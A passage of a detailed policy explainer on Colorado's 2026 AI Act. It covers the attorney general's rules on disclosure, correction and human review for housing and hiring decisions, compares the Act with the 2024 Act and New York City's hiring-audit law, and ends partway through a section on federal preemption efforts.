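The August draft would require a company to make details about the tool available immediately through a link or toll-free number, or within ten business days of a written request. These details would include the name of each data source. For example, if an eviction record came from a court through a data broker, the company would have to name both the court and the broker, not just "public records."

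The October draft kept the requirement to name sources and added a presumption that the company knows where its vendors and their suppliers get their data. Crenshaw asked that companies list categories of sources instead, such as "consumer reporting agencies" or "public records." He reasoned that the Act calls for the "types, categories, and sources" of data, and that listing categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source.

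His argument is unconvincing because "category" and "source" mean different things. Eviction history is a category of data, while a county court is a source. An applicant needs to know the category to understand what the company considered, and the source to get a mistake corrected.

Crenshaw has a better case against the presumption of knowledge. The Act requires these details only to the extent that the developer supplies them. A landlord may know which screening company she pays but have no way to learn which brokers supplied that company. Presuming she knows would hold her responsible for information the Act does not clearly require her to have.

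### Access to data and corrections

Under both drafts, a person who requests personal data would also receive the software's final score, ranking, recommendation or other inference. Crenshaw proposed giving people only the categories of data used to produce a score. That would make errors harder to find and correct, because people would not see the specific data, such as the eviction entry in the Denver applicant's case.

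People cannot demand that a company correct a score, but under the August draft they could change one indirectly. If the man corrected the eviction record and asked for reconsideration, the landlord would have to repeat its decision-making process with the corrected data and send him the result.

The August draft also makes it easier to prove that data is wrong. If a company got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's own statement is enough. The landlord might argue that the screening report is a supporting document. The man could reply that the report only repeats the claim he disputes, and that a court record would be needed to support it.

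Often the landlord will not have the disputed data. The October draft would then give her fifteen days to send the applicant a list of every third party that has it, including what each one holds and how to exercise his rights with each. This would help him correct the error before the next landlord sees it. The Act itself does not clearly require her to do this.

Crenshaw called the requirement unrealistic and asked the department to limit it to the company that directly supplied the data and to allow 45 days to respond. A landlord with one apartment could find it difficult to name every company in the chain within fifteen days. But if she names only her supplier, the applicant may have to repeat his request to one company after another while the error remains in their records.

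### Human review

Human review appears in Rule 7.7 of the August draft and Rule 8.7 of the October draft, which Crenshaw considered more prescriptive than the Act requires. The August version calls for a reviewer who is not the original decision-maker or, where feasible, that person's subordinate. Senior managers must not steer the result, and the reviewer may not use automated decision-making technology to help with the review.

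The August draft defines a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, so the type of review depends on what went wrong. If the software malfunctioned, the company may have to fix it and run it again. If the software lacked important information, the reviewer should look at the evidence the person supplies.

The draft illustrates this with a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew her lease after software predicts that she will not pay. The software counted several rule violations, but its data did not show that an investigation had cleared her of some of them. Rerunning it on the same data would not help, so the reviewer must consider her evidence.

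In another example, a store's software rejects a customer's credit card application because her credit score is below the minimum. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and does not have to examine the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that a reviewer consider the primary evidence.

A disabled applicant's benefits may lower her tenant score even though her data is accurate and the software follows its design. A reviewer relying on the credit card example might end the review after confirming those two points. But the draft rules also expect a reviewer to consider additional evidence when a tool may have used the wrong factors, so her request should explain why the treatment of disability benefits is wrong, rather than only ask for another review.

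The August draft lists factors for judging whether a review is "commercially reasonable," such as the harm to the person, whether that harm can be reversed, the company's size, the cost and the availability of qualified reviewers. It presumes that review is reasonable after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need," and its example treats losing a lease as denial of a basic need.

A company can rebut that presumption by proving that review is impossible or could not change the outcome. The Denver landlord could argue that review would change nothing because she has already leased her only apartment. A large property company with other vacancies would have more trouble making that argument.

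Companies would have to acknowledge a request for review within ten days and finish the review within 45. They would have to respond with reasons specific to the person's evidence and keep a record of the reviewer's training, the evidence available and the justification for the result.

### What developers disclose

Landlords can explain and review scores only if developers give them enough information. The August draft calls for developers to include instructions, where appropriate, for determining the main factors behind an output. A reviewer needs to know those factors, and the Act's list of developer documents omits them. But the draft uses "should" for this duty and "must" for many others, so a developer could argue that the instructions are only recommended.

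A developer that withholds a trade secret would have to state its legal basis for doing so and still provide, in another form, enough information to meet the Act's requirements. For instance, a screening company could keep its exact formula secret while disclosing that evictions greatly reduce an applicant's score.

The August draft did not settle whether developers have to disclose testing. The department's statement of purpose listed testing among the subjects of the developer rules, but the proposed rules did not require developers to disclose it. In its notice, the department asked whether developers should disclose their test results and whether those that had done no testing should have to say so. Requiring developers to disclose that they had not tested would reduce the Act's advantage for those that never look for problems, but it would not require anyone to test.

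The notice also raised the question of who is responsible when a vendor runs the software and sends its customer only the results, as many screening companies do. One option would make the customer responsible for all the deployer's duties and require the vendor to help. Applicants could then send all their requests to one place, but a customer such as a landlord would depend on the vendor to answer them in time.

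### Time to comply

Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties they impose. He suggested a grace period or staged deadlines as alternatives. Adoption on November 19 gives companies about six weeks to change their notices, contracts and review procedures.

The department can do little about the main deadline of January 1, because the legislature wrote it into the Act. If Weiser delayed only the rules, companies would still have to send explanations and offer reviews, but with less guidance. A delay would have been more useful for the details that the rules add, such as naming every data source.

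Crenshaw also complained that the department had not published an estimate of the rules' costs. Colorado law gives anyone five days after the state publishes proposed rules to request a cost-benefit analysis, which is very little time for a small business to discover a proposal and estimate its cost.

Instead of offering a grace period, the department wrote in its October cover letter that Weiser would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while companies adapted. Under this policy, a landlord who misunderstands the new rules and sends an incomplete letter would probably not face enforcement at first. But the department did not define these violations in the cover letter, and the Act does not require a violation to be intentional. Crenshaw asked the department to put the policy in the rules. Otherwise Jena Griswold, who succeeds Weiser in January,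 can adopt a different one.

Adopting the rules also started the 28-day period in which xAI can ask for an injunction under the April court order. If the court counts from November 19, xAI has until December 17.

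## What does the law change for employers and job applicants?

From January 1, 2027, the Act's duties of notice, explanation, correction and human review apply to employers that let software materially influence whom they hire, promote or dismiss. Employers have generally been free to reject applicants without giving a reason, so for many of them, having to explain a rejection will be the biggest change.

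### Which workplace decisions count

The Act covers employment and any opportunity that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship." Hiring and dismissal clearly qualify. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules also treat promotions as covered, though an employer might object that a promotion creates no new relationship. In the draft's example, six years of performance scores and a coding test lead software not to recommend a developer for a management job. Two people review the recommendation, but the employer still has to send her an explanation that names both reasons.

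The Act also covers decisions about pay, because it lists compensation. Whether it covers discipline depends on the consequences. An unpaid suspension probably counts because the worker loses pay, but a verbal warning with no such loss probably gives her no right to an explanation. If the employer later dismisses her because of several warnings that software prompted, she could argue that the software influenced the dismissal.

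The Act exempts routine scheduling and workflow management only if they do not materially influence pay or access to work. Software that moves a cashier's shift from Tuesday to Wednesday is outside the law, but if it cuts her week from 35 hours to 18, her employer would have difficulty arguing that the change is routine.

The exclusion for advertising and search also applies to recruiting, so a qualified person who doesn't appear in a recruiter's search of a professional network has no rights under the Act.

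### Who is protected

The law protects employees and job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone else whom a business operating in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity there. The employment law firm Littler writes that the law does not apply to applicants and employees who live elsewhere. That reading is too narrow, because a Kansas resident who applies for a job in Denver is being evaluated for an opportunity in Colorado. Littler's reading is more plausible for a Kansas resident who applies for a job in Kansas with a company that also operates in Denver.

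The Act's employment domain does not cover independent contractors, because they have no employer-employee relationship with the company that hires them. A delivery driver whose app shuts him out after his ratings drop would ordinarily have no right to an explanation. However, a contract that calls him a contractor is not enough to make him one. The Act takes its definition of "employee" from Colorado's wage law, under which his status depends on how much control the company has over his work and whether he really runs an independent trade.

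Insurers and hospitals that are exempt in their main business have the same duties as other employers when they hire. A hospital may therefore have to give a nurse it rejects for a job a fuller explanation than it has to give a patient.

The Act is less clear about staffing agencies. If an agency runs the software and sends an employer its five highest-scoring candidates, either company could be the deployer. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, the attorney general asked for comments on which company should carry the duties. Until the companies agree on who writes to rejected candidates, each may assume the other is doing it.

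### Common tools

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it, as these examples show:

| Tool | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé ranking | A recruiter opens only the ten highest-ranked résumés | A recruiter reads every résumé and decides before seeing the ranking |
| Video-interview scoring | A manager looks at the scores before choosing | The employer records interviews with scoring switched off |
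| Productivity scores | A warehouse dismisses its lowest-scoring workers | A supervisor uses the scores only to send help to a busy packing line |
| Interview-notes assistant | It adds "weak communicator," and the manager relies on that | It only drafts notes of what the candidate said |
| Recruiting chatbot | It rejects people who answer a question wrongly | It only books interviews |

Many employers will fall between the two columns, with a manager who considers a score along with much else. Staney describes an example from the adopted rules in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The rules presume that the score materially influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. An employer whose manager simply picks the highest-ranked candidate and considers no other evidence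 cannot rebut the presumption.

Evidence that the decision contradicted the software's output also helps the employer. If the software scored a candidate highly but the manager rejected them, the candidate may therefore get no explanation under the Act.

A recruiting chatbot may also fall under Colorado's separate chatbot law, HB 26-1263. Fisher Phillips warns that this matters most for shops and restaurants that take applications from 16- and 17-year-olds, because that law has special protections for teenagers. A chatbot that only books interviews would probably be exempt.

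### One rejected applicant

Suppose a Denver hospital advertises for a payroll clerk and receives 87 applications. A vendor's software scores each résumé, and the recruiter interviews the ten highest scorers. One applicant ranks 34th with a score of 62. She has worked in payroll since 2019, but the software misread her résumé and recorded that she left her job in 2021.

A link beside the posting's "apply" button leads to a notice that the hospital uses software to help choose whom to interview, with instructions for getting more information. The applicant cannot insist that a person read her application instead. Fisher Phillips points out that the Colorado Privacy Act's right to opt out of profiling does not cover employment data.

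The recruiter chooses the ten interviewees on January 25, 2027, so the hospital must write to the other 77 applicants by February 24. Each letter must describe the decision and the software's role. Under the August draft, the letter to the applicant who scored 62 would also have to include her score, the recruiter's role and the principal reasons for the rejection. If it cites "no payroll experience since 2021," she can see the mistake immediately.

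The draft gives other examples of what an employer would have to disclose:

- An employer combined a software score equally with its interviewers' scores.
- Software inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from her work history and location.
- An applicant was missing five years of employment history and a list of current licenses.
- A felony conviction from three years earlier led to an automatic rejection.

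The department added that its examples do not mean an employer may lawfully use such information. An employer that disclosed an inference about socioeconomic status might give the applicant evidence for a discrimination claim.

The payroll clerk can correct the incorrect end date listed for her job, but not her score of 62. Under the August draft, she could then have the hospital repeat its decision using the right date. The hospital could do so by rerunning the software, which might move her into the top ten or leave her in 20th place.

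She can also ask for a human review. Under the draft, the reviewer should be someone other than the recruiter or the recruiter's subordinates, if feasible. The reviewer would need to know enough about payroll work to judge her résumé. Staney reports that under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in the review, so the reviewer could not have a chatbot summarize her file. It's hard to tell from one résumé whether she deserved an interview, so a sensible reviewer would compare hers with those of the last few people who were interviewed.

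Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. He writes that they keep the draft's deadlines of ten days to confirm her request and 45 days to finish the review, and give the hospital 15 days to answer a request for more information about the software.

The draft would suspend the rejection during the review "where possible." Fisher Phillips considers this the most disruptive requirement for employers, because one request could hold a job open for about two months. Two months is probably the worst case, since the hospital could interview her as an eleventh candidate while continuing with the other ten. The requirement also gives employers a reason to fill the job before sending the letters on the thirtieth day, which the Act allows.

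The hospital must keep records showing its compliance until at least January 25, 2030. The August draft would also require it to keep a file on the review, including who did it, when, and why they reached their decision. Colorado's anti-discrimination law separately requires employers to keep application forms and hiring records for five years. The vendor must keep version numbers, change logs and notices to customers for three years, but this duty does not cover her résumé or score.

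### When the software uses a background report

In a similar case in the August draft, an employer also chooses ten of 87 applicants, but its software uses a consumer report, such as a background check. The employer already has to send the 77 rejected applicants a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. As with a landlord's screening report, the draft would let the employer rely on that notice without disclosing the software's role or the principal reasons for the rejection.

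These applicants would learn less from the letter than the payroll clerk did, but federal law requires an employer to give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

Fisher Phillips cautions that many vendors of AI assessments say they are not consumer reporting agencies. If a vendor is right, its customers cannot use the shorter notice.

### Five thousand applicants

Suppose a large retailer receives 5,000 applications for a trainee program. Software ranks them, recruiters interview 50 people, and nobody opens the other 4,950 applications. The retailer must send each of the rejected applicants an explanation. Software can draft most of these explanations, because the ban on AI assistance applies only to the review.

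If 2% of the 4,950 ask for a review, the retailer has 99 to complete. That rate is an assumption, and so are the other figures in this table, which puts a reviewer's time at $50 an hour:

| Share who ask | Reviews | At 30 minutes each | At two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99 | 50 hours, $2,475 | 198 hours, $9,900 |
| 10% | 495 | 248 hours, $12,375 | 990 hours, $49,500 |

At the low end, one person could finish the reviews by doing about three each working day for 45 days. At the high end, the retailer would need four people reviewing full time. These estimates exclude training, record-keeping and requests to correct data.

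The retailer must offer reviews only "to the extent commercially reasonable," but a company of its size could hardly show that 99 half-hour reviews were too many. The reviews would take about 50 hours. Reading all 4,950 applications for two minutes each would have taken 165 hours, so the retailer would still save time by using the software.

The limit matters more in the most expensive case, or if a company with ten employees advertises a remote job and receives 5,000 applications. That company could shorten its reviews rather than refuse them, for example by spending fifteen minutes checking each résumé against the job's requirements and reserving longer reviews for people who point out a specific mistake.

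People who lose their jobs may have a stronger right to a review than applicants do. Ogletree Deakins thinks a dismissal could trigger the August draft's presumption in favor of review, which applies to a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need." This is plausible because people pay for food and housing with their wages. But an employer could argue that it can reverse a dismissal by reinstating the worker, and the draft's examples of a basic need concern housing.

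### Employers and unions

Business groups mainly wanted more time and less detailed rules. Crenshaw, commenting for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the department to at least stagger the deadlines, starting with the highest-impact duties, such as human review. This would have given employers longer to prepare their other procedures. Ogletree Deakins wrote that the proposed rules would "substantially increase compliance obligations" beyond the Act itself, which is a fair description of the requirements for rejection letters and review files.

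Fisher Phillips advised employers to file comments through trade associations, warning that lawyers could later obtain and quote an individual employer's account of how its screening works or how often its reviewers override the software. An association can give the department that evidence without tying it to a single employer.

At the May hearing, the Colorado Education Association supported the bill, while the Boulder Area Labor Council and CWA Local 7799, part of the Communications Workers of America, sought amendments. The Act gives unions no formal role. An employer does not have to tell a union that it is introducing productivity scores, and the rights to correction and review belong to the individual worker. But the Act leaves existing rights in place, so a union contract can offer more protection. For example, a contract might let a warehouse worker dismissed over a low score take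 a grievance to an outside arbitrator, whereas under the Act her employer chooses the reviewer.

A current employee may also hesitate to challenge a score that her manager relies on. The August draft would forbid employers from retaliating against people who use their rights, but she could not sue under the Act if her employer retaliated.

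## Does the new law protect people less than the old one would have?

Judging by its text, the 2026 Act protects people less than the 2024 Act would have. It does far less to uncover discrimination that nobody has complained about, and roughly as much to help someone whose file contains a mistake. But the 2024 Act never took effect, and many supporters of the replacement were comparing it with having no law at all.

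Dennis Dougherty, executive director of the Colorado AFL-CIO, told a House committee that the bill rolled back needed protections and should not be a model for other states. He also said, "This may be the best we can do right now," according to TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. After the final vote, the federation's legislative director, Kjersten Forseth, speaking for a coalition of labor and consumer groups, called the bill "a good first step," The Colorado Sun reported.

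### Looking for bias in advance

Critics mainly wanted companies to look for bias before their software affected anyone. An impact assessment might reveal a flaw in a lender's software before anyone applies for a loan, whereas an explanation arrives after the lender has refused someone. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called dropping the assessments "the wrong choice" in the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). She sympathized with small companies but did not think the burden justified dropping them.

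Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the bill put more of the work on individuals but still gave them "some traction for accountability." He compared the old rules to walking and the new ones to crawling.

Rodriguez also wanted the assessments. The Miami Herald reported that he privately tried to restore them to SB 26-189, but gave up because the change could have broken the work group's agreement. Companies that completed an assessment would have received some legal protection. That could have encouraged companies to test their software, but it could also have protected a company whose assessment looked thorough but missed a problem.

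Jim Samuel, who studies AI at Rutgers University, defended the bill's approach, arguing that data will always contain bias because people are biased, and that altering the data would have unintended consequences. He thought the law should instead give people explanations and protect them when discrimination comes to light. But the 2024 Act required reasonable care rather than perfect software. Samuel's argument also leaves open how discrimination would come to light if nobody has to look for it.

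Goodwin argues that companies may test their software anyway. The new law stops developers and deployers from using contracts to pass on the cost of their own discrimination, so both have a reason to look for problems and keep evidence that they were careful. A screening company that might have to pay $70,000 of a $100,000 judgment could well check its formula.

This incentive works only if the company expects someone to sue. FPF suggests that startups may prefer to risk a lawsuit rather than spend scarce money on precautions. Testing also carries a legal risk. If the screening company finds that its formula disadvantages disabled people, it has to disclose this to its customers as a known limitation, and a rejected applicant's lawyer may later ask for the results.

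### What one applicant can see

Suppose the property company with 300 employees scores 2,000 applicants in a year. It accepts 30% of the 1,800 who do not receive disability benefits (540 people), but only 12% of the 200 who do (24 people). The 176 rejected applicants who receive benefits each get a letter. Every one of those letters could be accurate without showing the difference in acceptance rates.

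The old law's yearly review would have given the company a reason to make that comparison. Under the 2026 Act, an applicant who suspects discrimination has to start with her own letter. If it lists "source of income" as a reason, she has something to show a lawyer, and in a lawsuit she could seek the results for other applicants. If it just says her score was too low, she may never reach a lawsuit.

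Supporters were right that an explanation can help someone bring a discrimination claim, which FPF lists among the advantages of keeping the disclosures. Rodriguez said that people who lose out on a job or a home "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision" (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The statute requires less than that. The requirement to give principal reasons comes from the August draft of the attorney general's rules, which he revised before adopting them in November.

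The 2024 Act would also have given her the principal reasons, and it might have left her better evidence. FPF thinks a company's compliance documents would probably have been usable in an ordinary discrimination case. An assessment showing that the company knew about the 12% figure would have helped her more than any letter. The new law's explanations give people evidence they lacked in 2026, but not more than the old law would have given them.

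Representative Jennifer Bacon, one of the bill's House sponsors, defended ending developers' reports to the attorney general. She said developers should explain their systems to the businesses that use them rather than to the state's chief law enforcement officer, TSS Colorado reported. A landlord who uses such a system needs that explanation more than the attorney general does, but she sees only her own applicants. The attorney general could have noticed the same problem in reports from several developers.

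Before the replacement, Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* argued that people often have no recourse when an algorithm rejects them using incorrect or biased information. It cited a May 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 adults, in which large majorities wanted explanations and a right to correct their data when employers use AI in hiring. The 2026 Act keeps both. The survey is good evidence that people value those rights, but it does not show how they would weigh the loss of impact assessments.

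### Suing over a missing notice

Consumer Reports, the research institute Data & Society, and the nonprofit workers' law firm Towards Justice asked the Senate committee to amend the bill. Reed Smith (2026) summarized the main arguments for amendment at that hearing but did not say who made each one. Some witnesses criticized the cure period, some wanted fuller disclosures, and others said people needed a right to sue because the attorney general's office had limited resources.

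Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, made the last argument on the House floor. He voted for the bill but said it did "nowhere near enough to protect the people of Colorado," and promised to return with stronger legislation the following year.

The concern about resources is well founded, since the Colorado General Assembly funded no new investigators.

People cannot sue under the new law, but they could not have sued under the 2024 Act either, so Colorado did not introduce this weakness in 2026. The cure period is a clearer loss of protection, because until 2030 a company can usually wait for the attorney general's notice instead of looking for its own violations. Dougherty's federation and several other groups unsuccessfully asked the sponsors to remove it.

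Existing civil rights law still applies under the new law, as supporters pointed out, but the old law did not displace discrimination suits either. Forseth welcomed a new "path to hold developers accountable" for discrimination. The new law does add a ban on indemnity clauses, but how far an applicant can use the Act against a developer depends on how courts read its liability section.

### A law that could take effect

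Supporters' most practical argument was that the legislature could pass this bill and companies could comply with it. Kim Brown Wilmsen of the Colorado Technology Association called it "more workable" than the 2024 Act, according to TSS Colorado. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican who usually opposes regulation, said industry leaders "can live with this and can still work in Colorado." Polis had praised the work group's March draft as a way "to protect consumers and support innovation," in a statement reprinted in Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*.

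According to the Colorado General Assembly, the ACLU of Colorado supported the bill, and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition sent two witnesses in favor of it. TSS Colorado reported that supporters, from the ACLU to the Chamber of Commerce, thought the bill held companies responsible for discrimination without driving the AI industry to other states. The coalition's support deserves some weight because disabled applicants could lose a good deal when companies no longer have to look for bias. Its support suggests it preferred this bill to the alternatives at the time, which included another delay.

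Bacon told the House that the bill was "not a leap" but "a hop," and predicted that "literally anybody who worked on it" would say it didn't go far enough.

The 2024 Act had been postponed once and two attempts to amend it had failed, so its supporters had reason to doubt that it would ever operate as written. Even without another delay, it would have had to survive xAI's lawsuit, which mainly challenged the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. EPIC regretted the loss of that duty but noted that the new bill might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The new law is narrower, but it could do more for applicants if it survives and a court would have struck down the old one.

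So far, though, the new law is no easier to enforce than the old one, because the April court order covers both. For at least the first months, applicants will depend on companies choosing to send the notices.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

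The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. In the property company example, the ratio for applicants with disability benefits would be 12% divided by 30%, or 0.4. U.S. employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But New York's audits cover only race and gender, so they would not reveal a disparity related to disability.

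Early compliance with New York City's law on automated hiring tools was low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

The remaining employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has concluded that it is exempt, or uses no such software. Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

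The New York State Comptroller's auditors later reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had identified one case of noncompliance, while the state auditors found 17 instances of potential noncompliance that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Those 17 instances may not all be violations, because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty telling who was covered.

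The city had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. As a result, applicants often did not know that software was screening them. An agency that waits for complaints will receive few from such applicants.

Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. These changes apply to the department's work in general, so they are not yet evidence that more employers are following the hiring law.

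Even a completed audit can leave much unknown. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not settle whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The rules also let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits under the law and found problems with the reliability of the data and the choice of groups included. They work for a company that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in more demanding audits, but the narrow coverage of race and gender supports their criticism of which groups are included.

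### What New York can show about Colorado

New York's law differs from both Colorado laws in ways that limit the comparison:

| | New York City | Colorado's 2024 Act | Colorado's 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks for bias | An independent auditor, yearly | The deployer itself, yearly | Nobody has to |
| What the public sees | A summary of the audit's results | A general statement about systems and risks | No bias results |
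| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after a rejection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1,500 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

New York City's experience gives little reason to think the 2024 Act would have protected people well. The city required employers to publish a specific calculation done by an outsider, and few employers in the early sample had done so. Colorado's old law would have let companies write their own assessments, and only the attorney general could have demanded to see them. A company that wrongly decided its software wasn't covered might have gone unnoticed for years.

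The experience is at least as discouraging for the 2026 Act, which relies on notices. Colorado companies will also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An applicant who gets no explanation will not know whether the landlord used no software, used software without relying on it, or ignored the law.

Colorado's law has some advantages over New York's. New York's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the law by giving an interview slightly more weight than a score. The rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on November 19, as Staney quotes them, instead presume that a score influenced the decision if the company reviewed it before or while deciding. The company then needs evidence to claim otherwise. Colorado's higher penalty may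 also help, although New York can count each day of use as a separate violation.

New York's results cannot show how many Colorado companies would have found discrimination through impact assessments, or what they would have done about it. No company ever had to complete an assessment under the 2024 Act. The Act would also have required deployers to use reasonable care, while New York's law requires employers to publish a poor ratio but does not itself require them to fix the tool.

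### Do people overrule biased software?

The 2026 Act relies on human review to correct bad decisions. Two recent experiments suggest that people often follow biased recommendations, even when they are free to reject them.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés from equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. The researchers varied how strongly simulated AI recommendations favored particular racial groups. Participants who saw no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one group, participants favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

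*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study for the European Commission's research service. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Their choices showed less gender bias when the system was fair, although their own biases still had some effect.

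Both experiments support the critics' case for testing software in advance, because in both, biased advice produced more biased decisions and the people involved did not reliably correct it. They also cast doubt on one way a company can avoid the 2026 Act. A manager who sees a score before reviewing the file may sincerely believe she decided independently. The company could use her review to rebut the presumption of influence, even though the score may have changed how she read the rest of the file.

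The experiments are weaker evidence about the reviews the Act gives people after a rejection. Participants saw the recommendation while making a first decision, whereas Colorado's reviewer examines the case later, with training, the underlying evidence and usually an objection from the person affected. Neither experiment tested that combination. Wilson and colleagues did find that participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, which suggests that preparation can help.

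How well a review works will probably also depend on what the applicant can show. A reviewer can act more easily on a court record with the wrong birth date than on an argument that a formula treats disability benefits unfairly.

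## Can the federal government override the law?

Congress could override the 2026 Act by passing a federal law, but it has not. The Trump administration has attacked Colorado's AI law in an executive order and in a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Neither document can override a state law by itself.

### How preemption works

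Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Lawyers call this *preemption*, and its reach depends on the kind of federal measure:

- An act of Congress can preempt state law, either expressly or by implication.
- A federal agency's rule can do so if Congress gave the agency power over the subject and the agency followed the required procedure.
- An executive order tells federal agencies what to do. Without authority from Congress, a president cannot use one to cancel a state law.
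- A policy statement explains how an agency reads a law it enforces. It does not bind states or courts.

Even when Congress has not expressly preempted a state law, courts may find it preempted because federal law covers the whole field and leaves no room for the states, because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if a federal statute forbade landlords to reveal tenant scores and Colorado required them to, a Colorado landlord could not obey both, so the federal statute would prevail.

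A court can also strike down a state law for violating the Constitution. In the suit over the 2024 Act, xAI and the Justice Department have asked the court to do so, but neither has argued that a federal statute preempts Colorado's law.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on December 11. Colorado is the only state it names. According to the order, the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination could even make AI models give false answers so that protected groups do not experience a "differential treatment or impact." That phrase comes from the 2024 Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, but the order leaves out the word before it, "unlawful." The 2026 Act drops that definition.

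The order calls for the president's advisers to draft legislation for Congress and gives several agencies instructions in the meantime. It does not declare any state law void.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's case, which no court has decided.

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. The administration's complaint about the 2024 Act concerned altered outputs. The 2026 Act is more open to the objection about disclosures, since most of its duties involve disclosure. But a review finished on time could only have assessed the 2024 Act, because Senator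 Rodriguez did not introduce the replacement until May.

The order uses federal money to pressure states in two ways. States on the Commerce list would lose access to Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) money for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could refuse discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws unless those states signed a binding agreement not to enforce those laws. Such an agreement would not preempt Colorado's law, so landlords would still owe applicants an explanation, but the attorney general would have promised not to sue landlords who didn't send one.

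Before Trump signed the order, Attorney General Phil Weiser wrote to congressional leaders that he was dismayed that the administration might withhold money because Colorado had adopted an anti-discrimination law for AI, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order banning states from creating cumbersome* (2025). Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported that Governor Polis still supported a national framework but was encouraged that Colorado could get its own law right in 2026.

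The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission was to begin within 90 days of the Commerce list. It is unclear whether Congress has given the commission, which regulates communications, any power over AI models.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026) lists the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws: the order itself, a White House legislative framework and the FTC's proposed statement. It does not include the Commerce review, the grant conditions or the communications standard.

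### The FTC's theory of deception

The order gave the FTC until March 11 to explain when federal law against deception preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. On July 1, seven weeks after Polis signed the 2026 Act, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft. The Federal Register published the draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on July 7, and comments closed on July 31. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

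In its press release, the FTC wrote that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to advance the state's ideological objectives. Sequeira pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the dispute. But the commission knew about the replacement. A passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to "Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act" as a law that might tempt companies to steer their systems.

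The theory starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices. Arnold &amp; Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) sets out how the commission applies this to AI:

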